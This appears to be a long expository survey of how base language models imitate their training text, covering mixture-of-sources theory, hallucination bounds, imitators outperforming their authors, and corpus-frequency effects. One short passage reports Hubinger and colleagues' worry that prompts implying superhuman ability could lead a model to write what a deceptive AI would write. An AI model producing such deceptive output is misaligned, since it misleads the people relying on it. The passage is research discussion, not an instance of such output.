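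The conditions are demanding. The main lemma requires the divergence between components to exceed 8 log(1/(c₁c₂)), where c₂ is a lower limit on the probability of any token in any context and c₁ is at most 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, c₂ cannot be above 1 in 100,000, so the divergence has to be at least 92 nats per example. If the components diverge by 0.3 nats per token, each example would need to be over 300 tokens long, whereas the example about nationalities works with a few words per line. The conditions are only sufficient, so prompts that fail them may still work. The theorem supports the general shape of the worked example but not its numbers, and it can't be used to calculate how many examples a real prompt needs.

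### When the source is missing from the corpus

Bayes' rule divides weight only among existing components. If a prompt comes from a new source, the weight shifts to whichever component gives the prompt the highest probability. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's concept appears in the corpus. When they tested a GINC transformer on prompts from five new concepts, in-context learning failed.

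In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how much worse prediction becomes when a sequence comes from a source outside the family used in training. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences and compared them with an ideal Bayesian predictor, which is given the family of sources but not the member that produced each sequence. In one experiment, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently. They then shuffled the symbols' meanings, so that the test sequences no longer belonged to the family. They calculated from the training family and the test source that the ideal predictor's extra loss would level off at 2.237 bits per token (1.55 nats) as the sequence grew. The transformer's extra loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.309 bits.

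The agreement was closer when the sequences came from the training distribution. For an equal mixture of three families, the ideal predictor averages the families' predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability. After four tokens, the losses of two four-layer transformers were within about 0.005 bits of the ideal. This is good evidence that a network can learn the mixture formula from next-token prediction alone. But the networks had at most 26 million parameters, and the sequences had at most 64 symbols. Feder and Urbanke also caution that matching the ideal loss does not prove that a network calculates posterior weights internally.

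They also changed the source partway through a sequence, with no signal to the predictors. The ideal predictor continued to model the sequence as coming from one source, so it adapted slowly, and the transformer's loss followed the same course. In the worked example, 40 tokens of encyclopedic text leave log odds of 8.1. If the prompt then turned into forum chat that favoured the other side by 0.3 nats per token, the odds would take another 27 tokens to become even. Web pages do change in this way, for instance where comments follow an article, so a realistic list of sources would have to include mixed pages.

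When the training data are very varied, it is less clear what counts as missing from them. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) refers to experiments in which the diversity of the training tasks determined which prior a network followed. According to Feder and Urbanke's description of this line of work, a network may act as though only its training tasks exist, or as though tasks could fall anywhere in a continuous range. If a web corpus is varied enough to produce the second behaviour, a base model could handle a style that no training document had, and the mixture formula with a fixed list of sources would underestimate the model's abilities.

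### When the fit is close but not exact

Xie and colleagues assume that the model matches the corpus distribution perfectly. In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) prove that a model can match it almost perfectly and still get the answer wrong. They take the same kind of mixture of hidden Markov models and change it only after certain long prompts made of examples, where they swap the probabilities of the two most likely outputs. The altered model then gets the answer wrong, but such prompts are so rare in the corpus distribution that the divergence between the two models can be arbitrarily small. For instance, if a prompt occurs once in 10²⁰ documents, an error of 10 nats in predicting what follows it adds only 10⁻¹⁹ nats to the average loss per document.

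If a prompt has zero probability in the corpus, the loss does not constrain what the model predicts after it. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings made of a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, then gave it prompts that no training string begins with, in which an a comes after a b. The transformer still made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs. Two other models, given extra training either to equalize the numbers or to avoid doing so, had the same test loss but very different success rates.

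The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies that come from a network's architecture and training. These biases matter for ordinary prompts too, because nearly every prompt of more than a few dozen tokens is new. The mixture formula gives the right answer for a perfect model, but whether an actual model comes close to it on a new prompt depends on how the network generalises, which the formula doesn't describe. Feder and Urbanke mention tests in which language models violated a condition that Bayesian predictors must satisfy.

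### Many ways to divide the same corpus

The mixture formula has a more basic problem, which would remain even if every model were perfect. In the invented corpus, "Canberra" follows "The capital of Australia is" 75% of the time. The corpus might consist of a reliable source that is always right, with a posterior weight of 0.75 after this prompt, and an unreliable one that is always wrong. It might also consist of two sources with equal weight, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, or of a single source that is right 75% of the time. All three descriptions give the same probabilities, so the model's output provides no evidence for one over another.

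The same is true of whole documents. If every distinct text were treated as its own source, the formula would still hold exactly, but it would only restate the corpus distribution. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference and Imputation for Incomplete Categorical Data* (2017) cites a proof that any joint distribution of several categorical variables is a finite mixture of components within which the variables are independent. Passages of a fixed number of tokens have such a distribution, so one could describe all web text as a mixture of sources in which no token depends on the one before it, though nobody would call those sources authors or websites. The paper also notes that the division into components isn't unique, although the joint distribution is.

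The problem is familiar in statistics. *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* (2018) gives the example of a mixture of three bell curves. There is only one way to divide it if every component must be a bell curve, but if components may take a somewhat wider range of shapes, there are three equally valid ways to divide it into two. According to *Uniform Consistency in Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2021), a unique answer requires extra assumptions, such as the classical condition that the candidate components be linearly independent. For text, this means fixing the candidate sources in advance and making sure that none is a weighted combination of the others.

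One can also describe in-context learning without mentioning sources. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as a small dataset. At each position, the network in effect fits a predictor to the tokens so far and uses it to predict the next one. The paper shows that the usual training loss equals the length of a compressed code built in this way, so training favours networks that find simple predictors quickly. This description is compatible with the mixture formula because both concern the same next-token probabilities. Success at in-context learning is therefore not evidence for any particular list of sources.

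The mixture account can't predict a model's behaviour until someone fixes the components independently of that behaviour. Otherwise, one can explain any surprising continuation afterwards by supposing that the prompt resembled some source containing similar text. A researcher could fix the components by sorting the corpus by website, training a separate small model on each group to estimate pₖ, and taking the prior weights from the corpus. They could then calculate the posterior weights for a new prompt and test a forecast, such as 78% accuracy after 13 tokens, against the model's behaviour.

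Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, carried out part of this programme. They sorted training text into eight domains according to the dataset it came from, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. Their network had a separate set of layers for each domain and shared its other parameters. For text of unknown origin, they used Bayes' rule to weight the eight sets by how well each had predicted the text so far. They tested this on eight new kinds of text, such as tweets and legal contracts. The average perplexity of their largest model was 17.1 with these weights, 20.1 with equal weights, and 21.1 with the best single domain for each kind of text. An ordinary network trained with comparable compute had a perplexity of 17.8. Posterior weights over independently defined sources therefore help to predict text, at least in a network designed to use them.

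The categories overlapped. For Reddit comments, the average weights were about 80% Reddit, 11% general web pages and 8% news. The Reddit layers alone had a perplexity of 30.6 on these comments, worse than the 28.1 of a weighted combination of all eight domains. Gururangan and colleagues concede that the definition of a domain is still debated. Dividing the text more finely, for instance by individual forum, might give more uniform sources, but it would leave less text for estimating each source's distribution.

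## Theory of how good an imitator's output can be

If a model matched its corpus distribution perfectly, the expected quality of its continuations at temperature 1 would equal the average quality of the corpus's continuations of the same prompt. If the corpus contained only true statements, for example, the model would never state a falsehood. In practice, models learn from a finite sample, which makes their facts less reliable than the text they learned from. Users also often sample at low temperatures, which can make the output better than any single author's. And some prompts call for text better than anything in the corpus, so there are no continuations to average.

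### Facts that occur once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often certain models hallucinate, meaning that they generate plausible falsehoods. The proof assumes an ideal corpus of n documents, drawn independently from one distribution, with at most one fact in each and no false statements. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, so no rule would let a reader work them out. This excludes facts like the answer to a sum, because a model can learn arithmetic.

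The missing mass is the probability that the next document contains a fact the corpus lacks. We can estimate it from the corpus alone by removing a random document and checking whether its fact appears in any other. It won't if the fact occurs only once, so the missing mass is roughly the share of documents whose fact occurs exactly once. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and Kalai and Vempala call facts that occur exactly once monofacts.

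The proof also requires calibration. Put all the statements to which a model gives the same probability into one group. The model is calibrated if its total probability for each group equals the share of real documents with a statement from that group. If a fifth of new documents will contain unseen facts, a calibrated model must give about a fifth of its probability to unseen statements. It has no information about which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

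hallucination rate ≥ monofact share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears only once, about half of a calibrated model's posts about lunches will be false.

This version is too weak for facts with few possible wrong answers. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so the third term alone is 0.82, and the formula gives no useful limit for birthdays if the monofact share is 20%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a tighter version, which also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know":

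error rate ≥ s − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question occurs only once, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. Suppose a corpus gives birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A calibrated model will then get at least 18.0% of birthdays wrong, with each question weighted by how often it occurs. The same theorem describes a calibrated algorithm that would get at most 20.1% wrong. With a million examples and the same share of single mentions, the lower limit falls to about 8%, because the allowance for chance is larger.

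The model may well have learned the 20 million birthdays it saw once, but their number is evidence of how many it never saw. Someone forecasting the model's answer about one person's birthday would therefore want to know how often the corpus mentions that person. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but a guess about a person missing from the corpus is wrong 364 times in 365.

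### Why error-free text does not remove the errors

Both theorems assume error-free training text, so cleaning the corpus can't bring the error rate below these limits. Real corpora also contain errors, which models may copy.

Kalai and colleagues explain the remaining errors by turning the model into a test of validity. The test accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. They apply it to an even mix of valid statements from the training distribution and random errors, and prove that

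error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate of the test − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

No test can recognise the right birthday of someone the corpus never mentions, so the model must sometimes generate wrong birthdays. The test can also fail because the model is too simple. A trigram model, an old kind that predicts each word from the previous two, chooses between "her mind" and "his mind" based only on the words "out of". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it chooses wrongly at least half the time, even if its corpus contains no errors.

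A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", or by reciting its corpus. Both strategies predict ordinary text badly, so pretraining discourages them. Exactly matching the true distribution would also avoid errors, but Kalai and colleagues say this would take a prohibitive amount of data.

Kalai and colleagues also show why training tends to produce calibration. δ is the rate at which the loss changes when one scales the probabilities of all the statements that pass the test up or down. When δ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, and training will probably find it. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this argument, since the base model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. Post-training can reduce hallucinations below the limit by making the model less calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues conclude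 that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

These theorems do not explain every hallucination. For example, models invent references, but Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for this, because publications usually appear in several catalogues and web pages. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

### Tests of the bound and replies to it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound on models that predict each item only from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, which listed actors, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%, whereas a calibrated model's rate would have had to reach nearly 100%. Miscalibration also rose, which would account for the gap.

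Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, to make models overconfident about them, reduced hallucination by up to 40%. Deduplication removes such repetition, so it might increase hallucination. Applying the bound to a real base model would require measuring the model's miscalibration and counting how often its corpus states each fact, but the audits of web corpora count pages and tokens instead.

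Calibration can lead to hallucination, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a badly calibrated model avoids it only if the model stops producing anything new. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, and more data alone can't prevent this. Das and Srivastava also point out that a "fact" in this framework is whatever the source can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, whenever it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

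The weakest assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this leaves almost no probability for new truths, whereas in science some untested claims are much more plausible than others. They add a "frontier" of plausible claims, each with a probability of being true between α and β. For every falsehood a model generates on the frontier, the expected number of discoveries is between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). That is one discovery per falsehood if every claim there has a 50% chance of being true, and one per nine falsehoods if the chance is 10%.

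To test the theory, they further trained two open-weight models on a database of materials, varying the share of chemical systems (sets of elements, such as iron and oxygen) that occurred only once. When asked for materials that entered the database later, the models recovered more of them as the share of one-off systems rose. In a separate test of one model on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, both correct and incorrect new answers increased. Repeating part of the training three or five times worsened calibration and flattened the relationship. Both models had already been through post-training, so this is indirect evidence about base models, but it suggests that the rare facts in a corpus make both new truths and errors more likely.

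### How an imitator can beat its authors

A model can also do better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues consider several authors who are equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect imitator's distribution is the average of theirs, so at temperature 1 its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best author's. Near temperature 0, however, the model picks the most common answer, as in a majority vote, and this can score higher than the best author.

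Suppose every question has two possible answers and 60% of authors get each one right, with different authors wrong on different questions. A model that matches their distribution of answers scores 60% when sampled at temperature 1, like a typical author, and 100% when it always gives the most likely answer. But if 60% of authors share a misconception on some questions, the most likely answer to those questions is always wrong.

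| Questions with a majority misconception | Score at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 10% | 58% | 65% | 90% |
| 30% | 54% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature helps as long as the majority is right on more than half the questions. It also makes errors more predictable, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time instead of, say, 60% of the time.

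Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to continue game records from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

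The benefit of a lower temperature came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players make different blunders, which a majority vote removes. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the network can't take this vote by counting past moves and has to generalise from similar games.

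The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were too similar, and they found less variety in that dataset. They also caution that a model's removal of errors is not evidence that it can devise solutions beyond human experts.

### Shared misconceptions and specialised authors

A model that gives its most likely answer can be right even when most of the authors it imitates are wrong, provided their wrong answers vary enough that the right one is the most common. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated text from 100 artificial authors who each knew 20% of a set of fictional facts and made independent errors about the rest. A small language model trained on this text answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1,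 its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

Real errors are rarely independent. Still, people tend to write more about what they know, and this can help an imitator even at temperature 1. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 50% on the other's, so each averages 70% across the two. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a perfect imitator scores 0.9 × 90% plus 0.1 × 50%, or 86%. This is consistent with the result about temperature 1, which assumes that all authors are equally likely to answer every question. Here, the subject of the prompt makes the expert the more likely author. In one experiment by Abreu and colleagues, a model learned nearly all the facts from a corpus whose authors each knew only 1% or 10% of them and wrote mostly about the ones they knew.

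Training a model further on its own most common answers is unlikely to correct a misconception. According to *SIMIT* (2026), a wrong answer that starts with a probability of at least 75% has at least a 98% chance of still being the majority answer after ten rounds of such training with 32 samples each. This result applies to training on one question in isolation, and training on many questions together could still correct some errors.

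### Asking for better text than the corpus contains

A user might try to get better output by describing it in the prompt, for instance with a title that promises the solution to an open problem. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had been through post-training, continued with an explanation that there is no single solution, which is a sensible prediction of what an article with that title would contain. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model produced an announcement of a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or just an imitation of a report that claims to have one.

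The prompt is only evidence about its author, who could be a brilliant researcher but could also be a crank or a parodist. Suppose a model, given the title, assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a genuine solution. An expert's endorsement that is 30 times as likely to accompany a genuine solution as a false one raises this to about 1 in 330. Three such endorsements, if independent, would raise it to 73%. But someone who invents one endorsement can easily invent three, so the second and third may add almost nothing. Even if the model identified the author as a genius, it would still need the ability to write what a genius would write.

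The corpus doesn't determine the starting figure of 1 in 10,000 either. If it contains no solution, models with practically the same loss can make very different predictions about what follows the title. Similarly, a model trained on text up to 2022 could treat an article dated 2050 as real text from the future or as fiction by a present-day writer, since both fit its training data. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100.

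Another candidate author is an AI. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 most likely came from human champions, but one from 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a prompt that implies superhuman ability and the growing share of AI-written text on the web both make an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a capable model might then write what a deceptive AI would write.

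They suggest training on text labelled with its web address and date, so that a user can specify a reliable source instead of hinting at one. They also advise users to make less ambitious requests. A user could try increasingly improbable prompts, measure the quality of the output, and stop when it no longer improves, because going further makes strange authors more likely without improving the result.

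Their argument does not strictly limit what an imitator can produce. Two of the three chess models outperformed every player in their data without a prompt asking for a stronger player. Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that required combining two facts when no single artificial author knew both. Their model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

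AI systems have gone much further in mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. The model had been post-trained, so its success doesn't show that a base model would produce such a result if simply given a prompt that introduces one.

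## Comparisons of models with their training text

When a model's training corpus is public, researchers can check how closely the model imitates it. The most direct method is to have the model continue the opening words of passages from the corpus, then compare its continuations with the original text.

### How varied the continuations are

A corpus usually contains only one continuation of any particular opening, which is too few to show how varied the continuations could have been. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, therefore pooled similar openings. They took the first few tokens of paragraphs in the corpus, usually three, and the two tokens that followed, then had the model continue the same openings. They used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, to score the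 similarity of each pair of openings and each pair of continuations between 0 and 1.

The similarities of n openings form an n × n matrix, K_X. Multiplying each entry by the similarity of the corresponding continuations gives a second matrix, K_XY, in which two samples count as alike only if both their openings and their continuations are alike. After division by n, the eigenvalues λᵢ of each matrix are never negative and add up to one, so one can calculate their entropy as if they were probabilities:

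H(A) = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

The conditional entropy is H(K_XY/n) − H(K_X/n), the variety of the whole samples minus the variety of their openings. Its exponential is an effective number of different continuations per opening. Suppose there are four samples, two with one opening and two with another, unrelated opening. If all four continuations are completely different, the effective number is 4 for the samples and 2 for the openings, which gives 4/2 = 2 continuations per opening. If the model always continues the same opening the same way, the result is 2/2 = 1.

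Wu and Farnia compared a model from the Olmo series with its training text, Dolma. They also compared two older open models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with their training text, the Pile, an English corpus of about 800 gigabytes from 22 sources. The table gives the effective number of continuations in samples of 20,000.

| | Corpus | Temperature 1 | Nucleus sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
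| Olmo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

At a temperature of 1, Olmo's continuations are 12% less varied than the real ones by this measure, and the other two models' are about 8% less varied. Only the column for this temperature is evidence of how well the models learned their corpora, because greedy decoding and nucleus sampling would make even a perfect model's output less varied. Greedy decoding is equivalent to a temperature near 0, and nucleus sampling here keeps only the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability.

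The absolute numbers mean little because they depend on the sample size and the similarity measure. With a different embedding model, Olmo's figures were 50 for the corpus and 40 at a temperature of 1. But the corpus was more varied than the model's output in every version of the test. Larger models did not come noticeably closer to the corpus's variety. At a temperature of 1, the shortfall was 11% for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, 10% for one with 6.9 billion, and 12% for the newer Olmo-3-7B.

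Wu and Farnia also counted the countries mentioned in the continuations. The real continuations mentioned 95 countries and Olmo's mentioned 83 at a temperature of 1. After accounting for how often each country was mentioned, the effective numbers were 54 and 42. With greedy decoding, "UK" and "United States" made up 40% of Olmo's mentions of countries, compared with 13% in the corpus. Forecasts of continuations based on corpus counts would therefore tend to underestimate common answers and overestimate rare ones, even at a temperature of 1.

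An opening of three tokens is an unusually weak prompt. Wu and Farnia also tested openings of 8 to 32 tokens with continuations of 16 to 64 tokens, representing the text slightly differently. At a temperature of 1, Olmo's shortfall in variety was 6% for 64-token continuations of 8-token openings, but only 1.5% for 16-token continuations of 32-token openings. The lack of variety may therefore be small for prompts of ordinary length.

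The cause of the gap is unknown. Training penalises a lack of variety, but only weakly if the missing continuations are rare. Part of the gap may also come from the test itself. Wu and Farnia used paragraphs of at least 500 characters from anywhere in a document, and gave the model only the opening. Three tokens aren't enough to identify the start of a long paragraph in the middle of a document, so even a perfect model of Dolma would be predicting a different population of texts. Longer openings would reduce this mismatch, which could explain why the gap shrinks as openings get longer. But they also leave fewer plausible continuations, which might shrink the gap anyway.

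Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. At a temperature of about 1.9, Olmo's output was as varied as the corpus, but about 7% of it fell outside the estimated range of the real continuations, and it was harder for a separate language model to predict than real text. Wu and Farnia had more success by generating ten continuations for each opening and giving more weight to the neglected ones, which left about 2% of the reweighted output outside the range. This output didn't match the corpus either, because it was much easier for the separate model to predict than real text, with a loss of 3.7 nats compared with 4.7.

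### Prompts without a topic

If a prompt contained no evidence about its source, each source's posterior weight would equal its share of the corpus. A perfect base model sampled at temperature 1 would then produce something like a random selection of its training documents.

The most likely outputs of some base models available in 2024 give limited evidence about their training text. With an empty prompt, Llama 3 8B produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question, Llama 2 produced a question about web programming, and Mistral's base model began a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Arithmetic quizzes are rare on the web, so Llama 3's developers may have added exam-like material. But a model's most likely output is not its typical output, because formulaic writing gets a higher probability when each token is easy to predict. The method can also miss added material. JetMoE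 produced ordinary C code, although its developers had openly used midtraining.

In a much larger survey, *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 samples from 16 models. All 16 had been through post-training, so the results are only indirect evidence of what pretraining produces. They left out the markers that normally set off a user's message in a chat, and each time gave the model one of 36 short prompts, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." The models wrote up to 4,096 tokens at a temperature of 1 with nucleus sampling, and a language model labelled each text by subject.

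The four model families differed in how often they wrote about each subject. Programming and mathematics made up 52% of the texts from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, compared with 23% of Qwen's and 20% of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote even less about these subjects and more about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects a large amount of exam material in its training data. These differences persisted when Kwon and Zou split the prompts into two random halves and when other language models labelled the texts.

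The survey did not compare these shares with the models' training corpora, so it can't show whether GPT-OSS writes about programming because of its pretraining data or its post-training. The prompts also contain some clues about the kind of document they come from. Openings such as "This article presents," led to more text about medicine and biology than other openings did, perhaps because they resemble the abstracts of research papers.

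These shares also do not predict what a model can do when asked. Less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts were about law, yet Kwon and Zou note that its results on legal tests are not necessarily worse than those of the other model families.

Kwon and Zou found that 6.8% of all outputs were repetitive, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. They counted a text as repetitive if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. The repetition tended to start late, on average after about 3,000 characters for DeepSeek and between 6,000 and 7,000 for Qwen and GPT-OSS. In over 96% of cases, the model continued until it reached the token limit.

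Loops may persist because repetition is evidence of more repetition. After five identical lines, the text looks more like a log file or a broken web page than an essay, so a good predictor would expect a sixth. This would not explain why loops begin. Kwon and Zou did not apply their definition to a corpus, so it is unclear whether loops are more common in the output than in the training data. Developers often remove highly repetitive pages, as Parmar and colleagues did, so imitation alone would probably produce few loops.

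The repeated phrases seem to come from different stages of training. Over a quarter of the repetitive texts from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite phrases such as "let me know", which suggests that chat data influenced them. One of Llama's repetitive texts consisted of invitations to follow someone on Facebook and Instagram, with links to real personal accounts that still worked in January 2026.

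### Frequent numbers and frequent facts

Researchers can also use a public corpus to predict which questions a model will answer correctly. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each whole number occurs in the Pile, then gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J-6B, a base model trained on it. With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. The model got 88% of additions right, and the difference there was 17 points. Even the least frequent numbers occurred millions of times in the corpus.

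In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant documents in their training text. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that matches different names for the same person or place. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when the English part of its training text contained around ten such documents, and over 55% when it contained around 10,000.

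These counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Ten documents may therefore include only three that state the fact. BLOOM still got about 75% of such questions wrong. The theorems about hallucination give a lower limit based on facts that occur only once, but BLOOM often failed on facts that its corpus probably stated several times.

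More recent open models show the same trend. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model called nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were frequent in its training corpus as on questions whose answers were rare. A model's average test score therefore depends heavily on how obscure the questions are. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) discusses how the usual evaluation practices hide failures on rare knowledge.

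Frequency in the training text is less useful for predicting whether a model knows a particular fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with about a billion parameters every 20,000 steps of pretraining. The model learned 8% of the facts it had encountered one to ten times since the previous test, and forgot 5.2% of those it had encountered more than a thousand times.

Forecasters may be able to estimate how often a fact appears in a model's training text even when the developer keeps that text secret. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to trivia questions in five corpora, including C4, the Pile and Wikipedia. The rank correlations between corpora were 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is relatively rare in one is usually relatively rare in the others. Kandpal and colleagues therefore used counts from an open corpus as estimates for GPT-3, whose training data is not public.

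### Is it frequency or difficulty?

GPT-J may do better on frequent questions because they are easier. The most frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Some of the results are hard to explain this way, such as a difference of over 20 points between multiplying by 24 and by 23. But Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim and may have missed confounding factors.

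In one task, how often a number appeared in the training text made almost no difference. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy, and it did as well on rare numbers as on frequent ones. The task only requires adding a zero, so the model may have learned a rule that works for any number. However, a score so close to 100% leaves little room for a gap between rare and frequent numbers.

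Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by checking how well people answered the same questions. People did best on the questions with few relevant training documents, where the models did worst. But these people had a Wikipedia passage in front of them, so the comparison shows only that the questions about rare facts were not badly worded or confusing, not how hard the facts are to remember.

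Changing the training data is a better test. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in C4. The deletion made little difference on questions with few relevant documents, because the first model had rarely answered them correctly.

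This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The deletion removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. A third model trained on C4 with a random 30% deleted would have shown how much of the decline came from the shorter training.

Other results suggest that frequency affects more than recall. Nanochat also did better on questions with frequent answers even when the prompt included evidence. Gaps in its memory can't fully explain this, since it could have found the answer in the prompt. Either the model uses familiar names more easily, or questions about them are easier in some other way.

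A model may also answer from familiarity instead of knowledge. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested a small Olmo 2 model during its first 1,000 training steps on questions such as which of two countries is larger. Its answers followed how often each name occurred in the corpus. Choosing the more frequent name gives the right answer whenever the larger country is also mentioned more often, so it can look like knowledge of geography. The model would predictably be wrong when comparing a small country that is often in the news with a large one that isn't.

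*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared tasks of similar complexity that differ in how common they are in web text. It also varied the probability of the correct answer or the input. Its GPT-4 results, and the counting figures in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), show how large the differences could be.

| Task for GPT-4 | What varies | More common or probable | Less common or probable |
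|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the letters in a list | Answer (30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Reversing the order of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a simple cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding text in a cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, so difficulty can't explain the difference in the first row. But the 97% doesn't show that GPT-4 could count to 30 reliably. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, it answered 30 when there were 29 letters. A model that answered "30" for every list of about that length would always be right when there were 30 letters and wrong when there were 29.

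A Bayesian calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's imperfect counting favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1, but its training favours 30 over 29 by 10 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 3 in favour of 30, so the model gives the wrong answer 77% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time near 0. The same tendency can produce fluent mistakes, as when GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

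Although GPT-4 had also been through post-training, McCoy and colleagues attribute its errors to next-word prediction, because that stage of training is much longer. They describe this as a conjecture. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, which was also trained on reasoning, did substantially better than earlier models on many of these tests but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways.

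### Tracing outputs to documents

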